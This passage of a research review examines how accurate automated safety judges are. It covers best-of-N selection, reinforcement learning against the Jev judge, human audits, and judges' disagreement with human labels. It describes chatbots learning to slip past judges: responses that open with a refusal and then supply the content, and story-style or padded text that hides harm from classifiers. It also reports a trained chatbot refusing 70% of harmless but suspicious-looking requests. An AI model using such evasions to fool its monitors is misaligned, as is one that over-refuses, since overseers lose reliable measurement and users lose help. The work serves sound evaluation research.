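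For example, 90% of the responses to a prompt might be refusals and 10% harmless answers that engage with the topic, such as advice on preventing the crime in question. If the classifier never flags the refusals but wrongly flags 16% of the harmless answers, the measured hacking rate with N = 1 is 1.6%. With N = 256, a reward model that scores helpful answers highly nearly always selects one of these answers over a refusal. If its choice among them is unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, the measured rate rises to 16%, although no response is harmful.

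A reward model that scores refusals higher would make the rate fall instead. The split into exposure and competitive wins wouldn't reveal the mistake, because wrongly flagged answers would count as harmful answers that outscored safe ones. False alarms alone could therefore reproduce the main pattern in the results, including the reversal with Skywork.

There is reason to think some of the rise is real. HarmBench's classifier took no part in the filtering or ranking, so the system couldn't search directly for its mistakes. *HarmBench* forbids optimizing against this classifier for a similar reason. By contrast, *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes attacks that sample many outputs until a judge flags one as harmful, which increases the number of false alarms.

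With Beaver, GPT-5-mini's grades also fell as N increased. Its instructions were to give the lowest grade to any response that was unsafe or useless. If harmless, engaged answers had only replaced refusals, the grades should have stayed level or risen. The drop is only moderate evidence against that explanation, because a combined grade can fall for reasons other than harm, and it isn't clear how GPT-5-mini graded a sensible refusal of a harmful request.

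### The labels that would decide it

People could settle whether amplification took place by labelling a small number of responses. With N = 256, the system considers every response in the pool, so it returns at most one response for each of the 714 prompts. HarmBench's classifier flagged 13.4% of them, or about 95 responses, which one person could read in under two hours.

To test whether harm really rose, people would also have to label a similar number of flagged responses drawn at random from the N = 1 condition. Suppose they confirm 70% of those flags, which puts the rate of confirmed harm at 6.4%. If they also confirm 70% of the flags for N = 256, the rate has risen to 9.4%, and the reward model did amplify harm. If they confirm only 48%, the rate is still 6.4%, and the whole rise consists of false alarms. The difference between 70% and 48% is about three standard errors with 95 labels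 in each group, so that many labels could be enough to distinguish the two cases.

The annotators shouldn't know the classifier's verdict or the value of N. Mixing in unflagged responses would help hide both and would also reveal harm that the classifier missed. Of the 26 harmful Llama 3 responses in the data from Wan and colleagues, the classifier missed 16, 14 of which answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. The sample should include extra responses to such requests, with weights to correct for the oversampling.

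The annotators would also need a written rule for borderline cases. In response to an attack prompt requesting fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard flagged the story for violence, while HarmBench's classifier treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues required fake news to be plausible enough to cause harm, but counted hacking instructions as harmful even if they wouldn't work. Annotators using a different rule could find a different contamination rate in the same responses.

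## Reinforcement learning against a safety judge, with two reference judges and a human audit (2026)

Wachi and colleagues, the Qwen Team, and Ball and Haupt did not have anyone read the answers that optimization produced. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues trained chatbots with 7 and 8 billion parameters against a safety judge, tracked the remaining harm with two other judges, and then had two annotators label a sample of it, though only 200 answers.

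### A judge with a confidence gate

The main judge was Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. A developer sends Jev some material and one or more questions, and it returns a probability for each permitted answer rather than text. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, gives a price of $0.042 per million input tokens and response times of half a second or less, and describes the probabilities as calibrated. Scoring a whole training run cost Lee and colleagues about $2.

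They asked Jev whether a response contained content that meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property or society. This is a broad question for such a model. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to Jev recommends questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds, and advises splitting up anything that needs longer reasoning.

Developers often combine a cheap judge with a confidence gate, which accepts the judge's verdict if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a stronger judge. If the judge gives a probability of harm p, its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *JEV-as-a-Judge* on 1,610 pairs of answers. Jev first judged which answer was better, and GPT-6 served as the stronger judge. The system sent 31% of the pairs to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the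 cost. Jev's confidence was a less reliable guide to whether its verdict was correct when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one.

Lee and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.93, the lowest at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% correct on 100 human-labelled responses. Jev therefore confidently passes a response if p is below 0.07 and confidently flags it if p is at least 0.93. A harmful response with p below 0.07 is a "confident miss", which never goes to the stronger judge.

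A judge can meet this accuracy rule and still miss a lot of harm. On 1,609 other responses from WildGuard's test set, Jev was confident about roughly 1,300 and wrong on 30 of those, an error rate of 2.3%. But all 30 errors were harmful responses it had passed, and they made up 11.2% of the 267 harmful responses in the set.

The threshold may also be wrong for other kinds of text. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on 44 benchmarks for failures such as deception and compliance with harmful requests. On responses to StrongREJECT's harmful requests, Jev agreed with human labels about as well as the benchmark's own scorer did (a kappa of 0.809 against 0.811). But its average probability on a benchmark often differed from the true share of failures, so a threshold that worked on one benchmark could work badly on another. Training creates a similar problem because it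 changes the text the judge scores.

### The training runs

The starting chatbots were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each run had 300 steps, and in each step the chatbot wrote eight responses to each of 32 prompts, or 76,800 responses per run. The prompt pool was 40% harmful, 30% borderline and 30% ordinary requests.

In the main condition, the reward for a response to a harmful prompt was 1 − p. For other prompts, the reward was one minus Jev's probability that the response was a refusal, to discourage the chatbot from refusing everything. Other conditions added a helpfulness score, turned the harm score into a yes-or-no verdict, or replaced Jev with WildGuard. Two more conditions used verdicts from GPT-4o-mini for some or all responses to harmful prompts. Each condition had two runs with different random seeds.

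Two reference judges measured harm without affecting the reward. One, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, scored every response. Lee and colleagues counted its "unsafe" label as harmful and its "controversial" label as safe. The other was gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored all responses to harmful prompts and a fifth of the rest. The two judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa between 0.56 and 0.62.

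### Share and amount

Lee and colleagues report two measures of confident misses, which they call the gate-pass rate and the passed-harm rate:

share = confident misses / harmful responses

amount = confident misses / all responses to harmful prompts

A reference judge decides which responses are harmful, and the amount is the harm rate multiplied by the share. The amount therefore falls whenever the harm rate drops by a larger factor than the share rises. That happened in the main run with Llama. Qwen3Guard's figures, converted to counts per 10,000 responses to harmful prompts, are:

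| | First 50 steps | Steps 150–299 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 1,030 | 300 | −71% |
| Confidently passed by Jev | 148 | 54 | −64% |
| Flagged by Jev or uncertain | 882 | 246 | −72% |
| Share confidently passed | 14% | 18% | |

Training removed most of both kinds of harm, but it removed a slightly smaller fraction of the kind that Jev passes. That kind therefore made up a larger share of the remaining harm, even though its amount fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. Lee and colleagues call this pattern "concentration" and reserve "escape" for a rise in the amount. Someone who saw only the share might conclude that the chatbot was learning to exploit Jev's mistakes.

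The share still matters to anyone who plans to add a stronger judge behind the gate. The share rose from 13% to 32% in the second run of the same condition, so by the end almost a third of the remaining harmful responses would not have reached such a judge.

### Eleven runs with the probability reward

Eleven runs used Jev's probability as the reward, including four with the helpfulness score and three with weaker or stronger optimization. By Qwen3Guard's labels, the amount of confidently passed harm fell by 25% to 97% in all 11 runs, and the fall was statistically significant in seven (a 95% interval for the change excluded zero). By gpt-oss's labels, the amount fell in 10 of the 11.

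This is fairly good evidence that the amount really fell, but it has some limits. The intervals account for variation between prompts but not between training runs, and two seeds are too few to estimate the latter well. Lee and colleagues fixed only the threshold rule in advance and based their criteria for passing and escape on the results. The comparison also leaves out steps 50 to 149, when training was sometimes unstable. In one run that used GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, the chatbot complied with 73% of HarmBench's harmful requests at step 100, compared with 28.7% before training and 7.7% at the end.

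The results contrast with those in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026). Wang trained small chatbots on school mathematics with a similar algorithm, using rewards from a language model that judged each solution without seeing the correct answer. In one pairing, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. At least 66% of the answers were both wrong and accepted after training, compared with at most 57% before, which is escape in the terms of Lee and colleagues.

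Wang found that better judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Late in training, the most accurate judge accepted about half of them, and the others accepted 76% to 99%.

Judge quality may explain part of the contrast, but the task may too. A chatbot can satisfy a safety judge on any harmful prompt by refusing, which it can already do. A small chatbot that is bad at mathematics has no equally easy way to produce correct answers, so learning to write convincing wrong ones may be the quickest way to increase its reward.

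The Jev-trained chatbots became less helpful. On ordinary instructions, every tested Llama checkpoint trained without the helpfulness score lost to the starting chatbot, and Llama's answers were much shorter by the end of training. Adding the helpfulness score raised Llama's final win rates to 59% and 53%, while compliance with HarmBench requests fell to between 1.7% and 3.3%. The score helped Qwen less, and one of the two Qwen chatbots refused 70% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, up from 18% before training.

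### The same judge with a binary reward

The amount of passed harm rose when Lee and colleagues used the same judge with a coarser reward, which was 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. These are the results for Llama, as percentages of responses to harmful prompts in the first 50 steps and in steps 150–299:

| Reward and run | Harmful by Qwen3Guard | Confident misses by Qwen3Guard | Confident misses by gpt-oss |
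|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability, first | 10.3 → 3.0 | 1.48 → 0.54 | 0.70 → 0.44 |
| Jev's probability, second | 13.9 → 4.0 | 1.74 → 1.30 | 1.12 → 0.72 |
| Jev, binary, first | 17.1 → 16.5 | 2.41 → 3.93 | 1.42 → 1.98 |
| Jev, binary, second | 19.5 → 12.4 | 2.00 → 3.74 | 1.49 → 2.16 |
| WildGuard, first | 8.8 → 0.4 | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.95 → 2.01 |
| WildGuard, second | 10.1 → 0.6 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 1.18 → 1.54 |

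With the binary reward, confident misses rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. In the second run, total harm fell by more than a third while confident misses nearly doubled. Compliance with HarmBench requests also fell, from 28.7% to about 16.5% in both runs, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have seen only an improvement.

One possible explanation is that the algorithm subtracts the average reward of the eight responses to a prompt from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. Suppose seven of the responses are refusals with p = 0.1%, and the eighth is a harmful answer with p = 5%. Jev confidently passes all eight. With the probability reward, the harmful answer still scores about 2.5 standard deviations below the group's average, the same penalty it would get if p were 99%. With the binary reward, all eight responses get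 a reward of 1, so the algorithm learns nothing from them. Jev's probabilities can therefore steer a chatbot away from some harmful answers that Jev passes, as long as Jev gives them slightly higher probabilities than it gives refusals.

Consistent with this explanation, 92% of groups had no difference in reward with the binary reward, compared with 70–75% with the probability reward. Lee and colleagues also point out that when binary rewards do differ within a group, they differ by more, but this probably matters little because dividing by the standard deviation cancels differences in scale.

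It is too early to say that binary rewards generally cause escape. Lee and colleagues tested Jev's binary reward only on Llama. When they used binary verdicts from GPT-4o-mini instead, passed harm rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, but none of these changes was significant.

They also report that the rise under Jev's binary reward was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 points. But these were only about 10% of the harmful prompts, so they account for just over a third of the total rise. The rest came from the other prompts, where the rise was 1.1 and 1.2 points.

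### WildGuard as the reward and two conflicting references

When WildGuard's probability was the reward, the conclusion depended on the reference judge. Confident misses stayed near 0.2% by Qwen3Guard's labels but rose in both runs by gpt-oss's labels. One of those increases, from 0.95% to 2.01%, was significant.

Most of the responses behind the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses from late in training unsafe. Feng and colleagues had already found that adding a sentence of refusal to harmful text can keep both WildGuard and Qwen3Guard from flagging it. Qwen3Guard was therefore a poor choice for checking a chatbot trained against WildGuard, even though the two models come from different teams.

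The reference judges' agreement before training did not predict this. Dividing gpt-oss's amount by its share gives the total harm rate according to its labels. In the run with the significant rise, that rate was about 9.8% in the first 50 steps, roughly a tenth higher than Qwen3Guard's 8.8%. In the late steps, it was 3.0%, about seven times Qwen3Guard's 0.4%.

The benchmarks also conflicted. Compliance with HarmBench requests fell from 28.7% to 4.0% and 6.3% in the two runs, while the average harm score on StrongREJECT rose from 0.018 to 0.046 and 0.031. If Lee and colleagues had used only Qwen3Guard and HarmBench, they would have seen no sign of a problem. They recommend two reference judges for this reason, but a disagreement between the two doesn't show which is right. No one read these 310 responses for the study, so it isn't known how many contained usable harmful content.

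### The human audit

The 200 responses that people read came from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs with the probability reward. Both runs had a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting chatbot, so they were among the least optimized in the study. They were also two of the four probability-reward runs in which the fall in passed harm was not significant.

Lee and colleagues chose the responses by the verdicts of Jev and Qwen3Guard. Here "flagged by Qwen3Guard" includes "controversial" responses:

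| Group | Responses | Harmful by final label | Harmful by either annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by Jev, safe by Qwen3Guard | 98 | 0.1% (weighted) | not reported |
| Passed by Jev, flagged by Qwen3Guard | 60 | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Jev uncertain | 40 | 22.5% | 30.0% |
| Confidently flagged by Jev | 2 | not reported | not reported |

Two annotators independently labelled each response "harmful", "harmless" or "cannot judge", using hazard guidelines from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. They disagreed on 29 responses, and for these Lee and colleagues used the label from the annotator they had designated to decide. For seven other responses that this annotator could not judge, they used the second annotator's label.

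Of the 60 responses that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, eight were harmful by the final label (13.3%, 95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%), so Qwen3Guard overstated this kind of harm by a factor of 7.5. Qwen3Guard labeled 18 of these responses "unsafe", the only label that counts as harmful in the training results. The final label confirmed two of the 18, a ninefold overstatement. Lee and colleagues summarize the overstatement as seven- to ninefold.

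The other six confirmed responses were among the 42 "controversial" ones. The more severe label was no more likely to be right (11% against 14%), but the numbers are far too small to conclude that it is uninformative.

As in the DeepMind study, the rarity of harm and the focus on cases where two judges disagree both make false alarms more likely, so the low confirmation rate doesn't mean that the reference judge is bad overall. But it does mean that the 0.54% in the main run isn't a measurement of real harm.

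### Who has to call a response harmful

The two annotators agreed on 85% of the responses that both could judge, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.21. Both annotators judged most responses harmless, so they would have agreed on about 81% by chance. When Rao and colleagues built WildGuard's test set, agreement on whether responses were harmful was higher, at 0.50. They had three annotators per response, took the majority verdict and dropped responses on which no two annotators agreed. Their set also has many plainly harmful and plainly harmless responses, whereas the audit deliberately included the disputed ones.

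With agreement this low, the rule for combining the labels largely determines the result. For the 60 flagged passes:

| A response is harmful if | Harmful responses | Share | Overstatement by Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| either annotator calls it harmful | 20 | 33.3% | 3 times |
| the final label is harmful | 8 | 13.3% | 7.5 times |
| both annotators call it harmful | 0 | 0% | no harm confirmed |

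Each of the 20 responses has a "harmful" label from only one annotator, so the two didn't agree on any confident miss. If Lee and colleagues had used the other annotator's labels, the share would have been at least 20%, because that annotator labeled 12 responses harmful that the designated annotator labeled harmless. The published interval of 5.0–23.3% covers sampling error but not the choice of annotator, so it understates the real uncertainty.

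*DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, shows the same effect on a larger sample. It reports disputes over 143 of 525 responses and an average kappa of 0.31. The harm rate was 17.5% among undisputed responses and 23.6% among all responses after a fifth rater settled the disputes. The overall rate would be 40% if all the disputed responses counted as harmful and 12.8% if none did.

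Careful annotators can still disagree in this way. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive language, where annotators had highlighted the words behind their choice of label. Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 73.1% had highlighted largely the same words, so they had apparently noticed the same things but drawn the line in different places. A third annotator in the audit would have produced a majority for every response, but if the audit's disagreements were of the same kind, that majority would only reflect where two of three people happened to draw the line.

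### What 200 labels can settle

The audit reasonably supports the claim that most of the flagged passes in these two runs were not clearly harmful. This holds under all three rules, and even under the most inclusive one, two-thirds of the flagged responses were harmless. The audit does not show that none of them was clearly harmful, because finding zero out of 60 is consistent with a true share of up to about 5%.

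The audit can't show that real harm fell during training, because all the responses it covered came from the end. By Qwen3Guard's labels, passed harm fell from 1.69% to 1.04% in one audited run and from 1.57% to 1.09% in the other. But if 13.3% of the flags were right at the end and only 8% or 9% at the beginning, the true amount would not have changed. Telling such percentages apart reliably takes more than 500 labelled flags from each period. The first 50 steps of one run produced only about 90 confident passes that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe, so researchers would have to generate many more responses from early checkpoints.

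The 0.1% estimate for responses that both judges considered safe is less reliable than it looks. Lee and colleagues labelled 15 refusals and 83 other responses from this group. Two of the 83 must have been harmful, because the audit found ten confident misses and eight were among the flagged passes. Refusals made up 94.5% of the group in the full data, so the other responses had a total weight of only 5.5%, which reduces 2 in 83 to about 0.1%. One harmful response among the 15 refusals would have raised the estimate to more than 6%. Large weights on a few labels made the DeepMind estimates fragile in the same way. The WildGuard runs also show why it is risky to assume that a response is harmless because it starts as a refusal.

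If the 0.1% is accurate, it is still a substantial part of the remaining harm. About 1.1% of late responses in these runs were confident passes labeled "unsafe". If the final label would confirm 11% of them, the confirmed ones would make up roughly 0.12% of late responses, about as much as the harm that neither judge noticed. A developer who had people check only Qwen3Guard's flags could therefore miss a large part of the harm. Each figure rests on two harmful responses, so either could easily be several times too high or too low.

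### The ten confident misses

Lee and colleagues gave the audited responses to other judges to see whether a stronger one would have caught the ten confident misses. GPT-4o-mini caught none. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught one, the same one that gpt-oss had flagged. Leniency alone does not explain their misses. Of the 40 responses Jev was uncertain about, nine were harmful by the final label. GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of those nine, but it also flagged about a quarter of the harmless responses.

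No confident miss had a "harmful" label from both annotators, so the judges that passed these ten responses mostly sided with one person against another. The models may all share a blind spot for subtle harm, or one annotator may have judged harmless responses too strictly. Lee and colleagues say that the blind spot seems to lie on a boundary that people also find unclear. With only ten cases, the true share of confident misses that a frontier model catches could be well above one in ten.

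Larger samples suggest that judges share mistakes even when no model has been trained against them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev with three language models on criteria from seven benchmarks with human labels, such as the quality of essays and chatbot replies. When Jev was most confidently wrong, the other models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched 50.3% of the time. Here too, some of the agreement may arise because the models apply different standards than the human raters. On most of the panels with graded scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings than people did.

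The study's best evidence on safety comes from before training. Jev confidently passed 30 harmful responses in WildGuard's test set, and WildGuard confidently passed 16 of those, about as many as Llama Guard 3 did and far more than independent errors would explain. A majority of annotators had labelled each of these responses harmful, so human error is a less likely explanation than in the audit. A newer version of Jev still confidently passed 29 harmful responses on the same test.

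Raising the gate's threshold from 0.93 to 0.99 cuts Jev's confident misses from 11.2% to 1.9% of the harmful responses, but it increases the share of all responses sent to the stronger judge from 19% to 63%. Sending a harmful response to the stronger judge also helps only if that judge flags it, and GPT-4o-mini flagged none of the ten misses in the audit.

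## Testing safety judges against 6,642 human labels (2026)

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March 2026 by researchers in Munich and Montréal, used 6,642 human labels to test four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's classifier. The audit by Lee and colleagues used 200. The Munich and Montréal researchers found that the judges did little better than a coin toss. When HarmBench's developers introduced their classifier in 2024, it agreed with people 93% of the time. Both results can be correct because they come from very different samples of responses.

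### Who labelled what

The researchers randomly selected 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and sent them to four chatbots: two sizes of Gemma 3 (1 billion and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen3 (32 billion). They sent each request as written and also used four known kinds of attack.

One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and most attempts end in a refusal. To avoid paying people to read refusals, the researchers scored every response with StrongREJECT, an older judge that rates harmfulness from 0 to 1. People labelled only responses that scored above 0.5. They saw the original request and rated the response on a five-point scale:

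| Level | Response | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses and explains why | Harmless |
| 2 | Seems to engage, but redirects or gives incomplete information | Harmless |
| 3 | Gives some relevant information, with heavy caveats or incomplete instructions | Harmful |
| 4 | Largely complies, with reservations | Harmful |
| 5 | Complies fully | Harmful |

The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired contractors through the company Labelbox to label the other 4,272. Contractors first had to pass a ten-example quiz. The researchers then reviewed 90 of the contractors' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether a response was harmful. Agreement was far higher than among the raters in the 2021 toxicity study, but the review covered only 2% of the contractors' work, and a reviewer who can see the first label may be inclined to accept it.

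The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 of 6,642 is 21.6%. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, because the paper also states that the number of responses falls from level 1 to level 5, which means the top three levels can't contain more than 60% of the responses. On these counts, people judged about 78% of StrongREJECT's flags to be false alarms.

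### Four judges on the flagged responses

For the main test, the researchers balanced the labels so that every combination of chatbot and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, which left 2,746 responses. The other two judges were Aegis-Guard and JailJudge.

The four judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text but 53% according to a figure caption. Three of them scored 51%, 54% and 59%. Accuracy also varied by chatbot. When the requests were sent as written, HarmBench's classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama's responses and 58% of those from the larger Gemma.

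A different cutoff would not have helped much. The researchers also measured AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. On Llama's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

Combining judges didn't solve the problem either. The researchers measured consensus with a score based on entropy. If a share p of the judges flags a response, then

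consensus = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With four judges, a unanimous verdict gets an agreement score of 1, a three-to-one split 0.19 and a tie 0. The researchers averaged this score for each of the 100 requests and found no clear relationship with how often the judges were right. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong. When three judges all misjudged a response, the fourth was usually wrong too. Three of the four judges were right 17%, 23% and 30% of the time when all the others were wrong.

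### Attack success after correction

Studies of attacks usually report a success rate, the share of requests for which a judge flags at least one response. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies this rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that people confirm. If an attack has a reported rate of 90% and the judge's precision on it is 20%, the corrected rate is 18%. That is lower than the 30% for an attack with a reported rate of 60% and a judge precision of 50%. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate.

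The correction is rough because it treats each successful request as if it had only one flagged response. If a request has five, each with an independent 21.6% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 70%. Responses to the same request are rarely independent, so the true figure would usually be lower, but multiplying by 21.6% can still lower the rate too much. For this reason, the researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request. The correction also ignores harmful responses that the judge missed, so it can only lower the rate.

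The researchers also followed some attacks during optimization and found that human ratings of harm stayed roughly level. However, the responses at every stage had already passed the StrongREJECT cutoff. The researchers acknowledge that this probably removed most refusals from the early stages, so harm looked high from the start. The level ratings therefore don't establish that the attacks were only getting better at fooling judges.

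### The effect of choosing responses by a judge's flags

Because StrongREJECT selected the responses for labelling, the accuracies also don't measure how well a judge would do on all of a chatbot's responses. Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 responses, 28 of them harmful, and StrongREJECT flags all 28 along with 100 harmless ones. It is right 99% of the time, but only 22% of its flags are correct, about the same share as in the study. A second judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would also be right 99% of the time. But it would flag every response in the labelled pool, so its accuracy would be exactly 50% once the pool was balanced between harmful and harmless responses.

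The study therefore measures how well other judges can tell StrongREJECT's correct flags from its false alarms. This matters for work such as the best-of-N experiment by Wachi and colleagues, which depends heavily on whether HarmBench's classifier flagged responses correctly. These results suggest that asking another classifier would not have settled that question. However, nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT passed, so the study gives no estimate of the harm among them, which research on residual harm needs.

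Balancing makes a score near 50% easier to get, since a judge that gives every response the same verdict will score 50%. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportions of harmful and harmless responses, so balancing can't explain why JailJudge's is low. The selection of responses can explain the low AUROC, because it removes the plain refusals that almost any judge would score as safest.

A judge can still be accurate on a test set without refusals, though. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested StrongREJECT on a human-labelled set that leaves out refusals and found an accuracy of 93.0% and an F1 score of 85.0%. Those figures imply that at least 74% of StrongREJECT's flags were correct, compared with 22% in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Repeated attempts could account for much of the difference. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 will produce about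 ten false alarms in 10,000 attempts at a single request, even if the chatbot never complies.

Some of the disagreement also comes from the labels, which are based on compliance. A judge that looks for real danger is marked wrong when it rates unworkable instructions as safe. The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is also hard to apply, because both descriptions mention incomplete information. *HarmBench* tells its classifier not to count vague or very short instances of the requested behaviour, some of which could fall under level 3. These different definitions may explain part of the low accuracy, but the paper doesn't separate their effect from the judges' mistakes.

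### One classifier, five accuracies

HarmBench tested its classifier under much easier conditions. It used the classifier's own verdicts to select about 600 responses, pairing flagged responses with passed ones, and had people label them. Many of these responses were probably clear cases. HarmBench had also used them to tune the GPT-4 instructions that produced the classifier's training labels, and to track accuracy through 15 rounds of training. The 93.2% agreement is therefore a weak measure of how well the classifier would match human labels on new responses.

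Other studies have since measured the same classifier on other samples:

| Human-labelled responses | Accuracy of HarmBench's classifier |
|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues: unfiltered responses, mostly refusals | 97.4% |
| *HarmBench*: the developers' own validation set | 93.2% |
| *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*: a set called JailbreakQR | 88.3% |
| *JailbreakBench*: responses to attacks, plus harmless lookalikes | 78.3% |
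| *A Coin Flip for Safety*: flagged by StrongREJECT and balanced, requests as written | 45% and 58% on two chatbots |

The 97.4% is the highest figure in the table, although it comes from the set in which the classifier missed almost half of the harmful responses. The results of all eight judges that Wan and colleagues tested show how much the easy responses matter. The judges were unanimous on 928 of the 1,040 responses and split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 harmful ones. The published totals are enough to work out each judge's accuracy on the split cases to within a few points:

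| Judge | Accuracy, all 1,040 | Accuracy, 112 split cases | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with written criteria, yes or no | 98.4% | 86–91% | 9 of 48 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.8% | 80–86% | 3 of 48 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 97.4% | 77–82% | 21 of 48 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 92.3% | 29–35% | 35 of 48 |
| Passing every response | 95.4% | 65% | 48 of 48 |

OpenAI's moderation service was right on 92% of all responses and about a third of the disputed ones. A program that labeled every response safe would have been more accurate on both. Most of the service's false alarms were refusals, mainly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

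Agreement between judges also appears much more reliable in this unfiltered set. The same totals imply that the human label contradicted at most seven of the 928 unanimous verdicts. Agreement is therefore good evidence on ordinary output, where most responses are refusals, but poor evidence on responses that a judge has already flagged by mistake. One person labeled these responses, which came from two older Llama chatbots, so the exact figures may not carry over.

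The choice of judge can reverse which model looks more vulnerable. By human labels, attacks succeeded about equally often against Llama 2 (4.2%) and Llama 3 (5.0%). HarmBench's classifier put the success rates at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation put them at 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3.

### What 96% agreement can conceal

High agreement also appears in newer work. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) edited chatbots' parameters to stop them answering harmful requests, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the safety judge. Two annotators independently labelled the responses of one chatbot, Qwen2-7B, and resolved disagreements by discussion. The judge agreed with the final labels on 95% to 98% of responses in every setting.

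There were 100 test requests per setting, so the errors can be worked out from the counts. These are the results for one of the two editing methods:

| Setting | Unsafe by judge | Unsafe by people | Agreement | False alarms | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, before editing | 84 | 88 | 96% | 0 | 4 |
| English, after editing | 7 | 3 | 96% | 4 | 0 |
| Chinese, after editing in Chinese | 5 | 3 | 98% | 2 | 0 |
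| Chinese, after editing in English | 3 | 2 | 97% | 2 | 1 |

Agreement in English was 96% both before and after editing, but the judge went from undercounting harm to overcounting it. The harm gap moved from +4 points to −4, so the judge understated the improvement. After editing, people rejected eight of the judge's 15 flags across the three settings, despite the high agreement.

Dong and colleagues conclude that their evaluation is reliable, and it largely is for their purpose, because a few errors hardly matter when unsafe responses drop from 88 to three. But the same judge would be poor at distinguishing a remaining rate of 1% from one of 3%.

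StrongREJECT's original validation, in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), shows a similar pattern with a graded score. The version of the judge trained for this task differed from human scores by an average of 0.084 on all responses, but by 0.244 on those in which people saw at least some harm.

### The same answers in another style

Changing the style of the same responses can also change a judge's accuracy. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from *JailbreakBench*'s human-labelled set and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, a news report and a story. People then labelled the new versions without seeing the judges' verdicts and agreed with the original labels in at least 99% of cases.

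The rewriting as stories had the largest effect:

| Judge | False passes, original | False passes, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The false-pass rate here is a percentage of the harmful responses, and the false-alarm rate is a percentage of the harmless ones. There were only 50 of each, so WildGuard's increase amounts to five responses. The increase for HarmBench's classifier, from six missed responses to 18, is harder to attribute to chance. Bullet lists slightly improved every judge's accuracy.

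A change like this could easily look like a safety improvement. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, and training makes its style more narrative without making it any safer. At the error rates in the table, the harm rate measured by HarmBench's classifier would fall from 28.6% to 19.0%. An experimenter who validated the classifier only on the starting chatbot would have no way to tell that the true rate was still 10%.

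WildGuard had the best accuracy on the original responses, but when Eiras and colleagues added unrelated harmless text to them, it classified all 50 harmful ones as safe. HarmBench's classifier was less accurate on the originals, but the added text affected it less. Accuracy on a standard set is a weak guide to how a judge will behave when text is changed in ways the set doesn't cover. Lyu and colleagues found much the same with their mathematics judges.

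### Does a larger guard make a better judge?

Experimenters often pick the larger of two models as the gold standard. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards, ranging from 110 million to 20 billion parameters, on 79,331 texts and found no clear link between size and the share of unsafe texts flagged. A version of Qwen3Guard with 4 billion parameters flagged 84% of the unsafe texts. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion, flagged 33%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion, flagged 25%.

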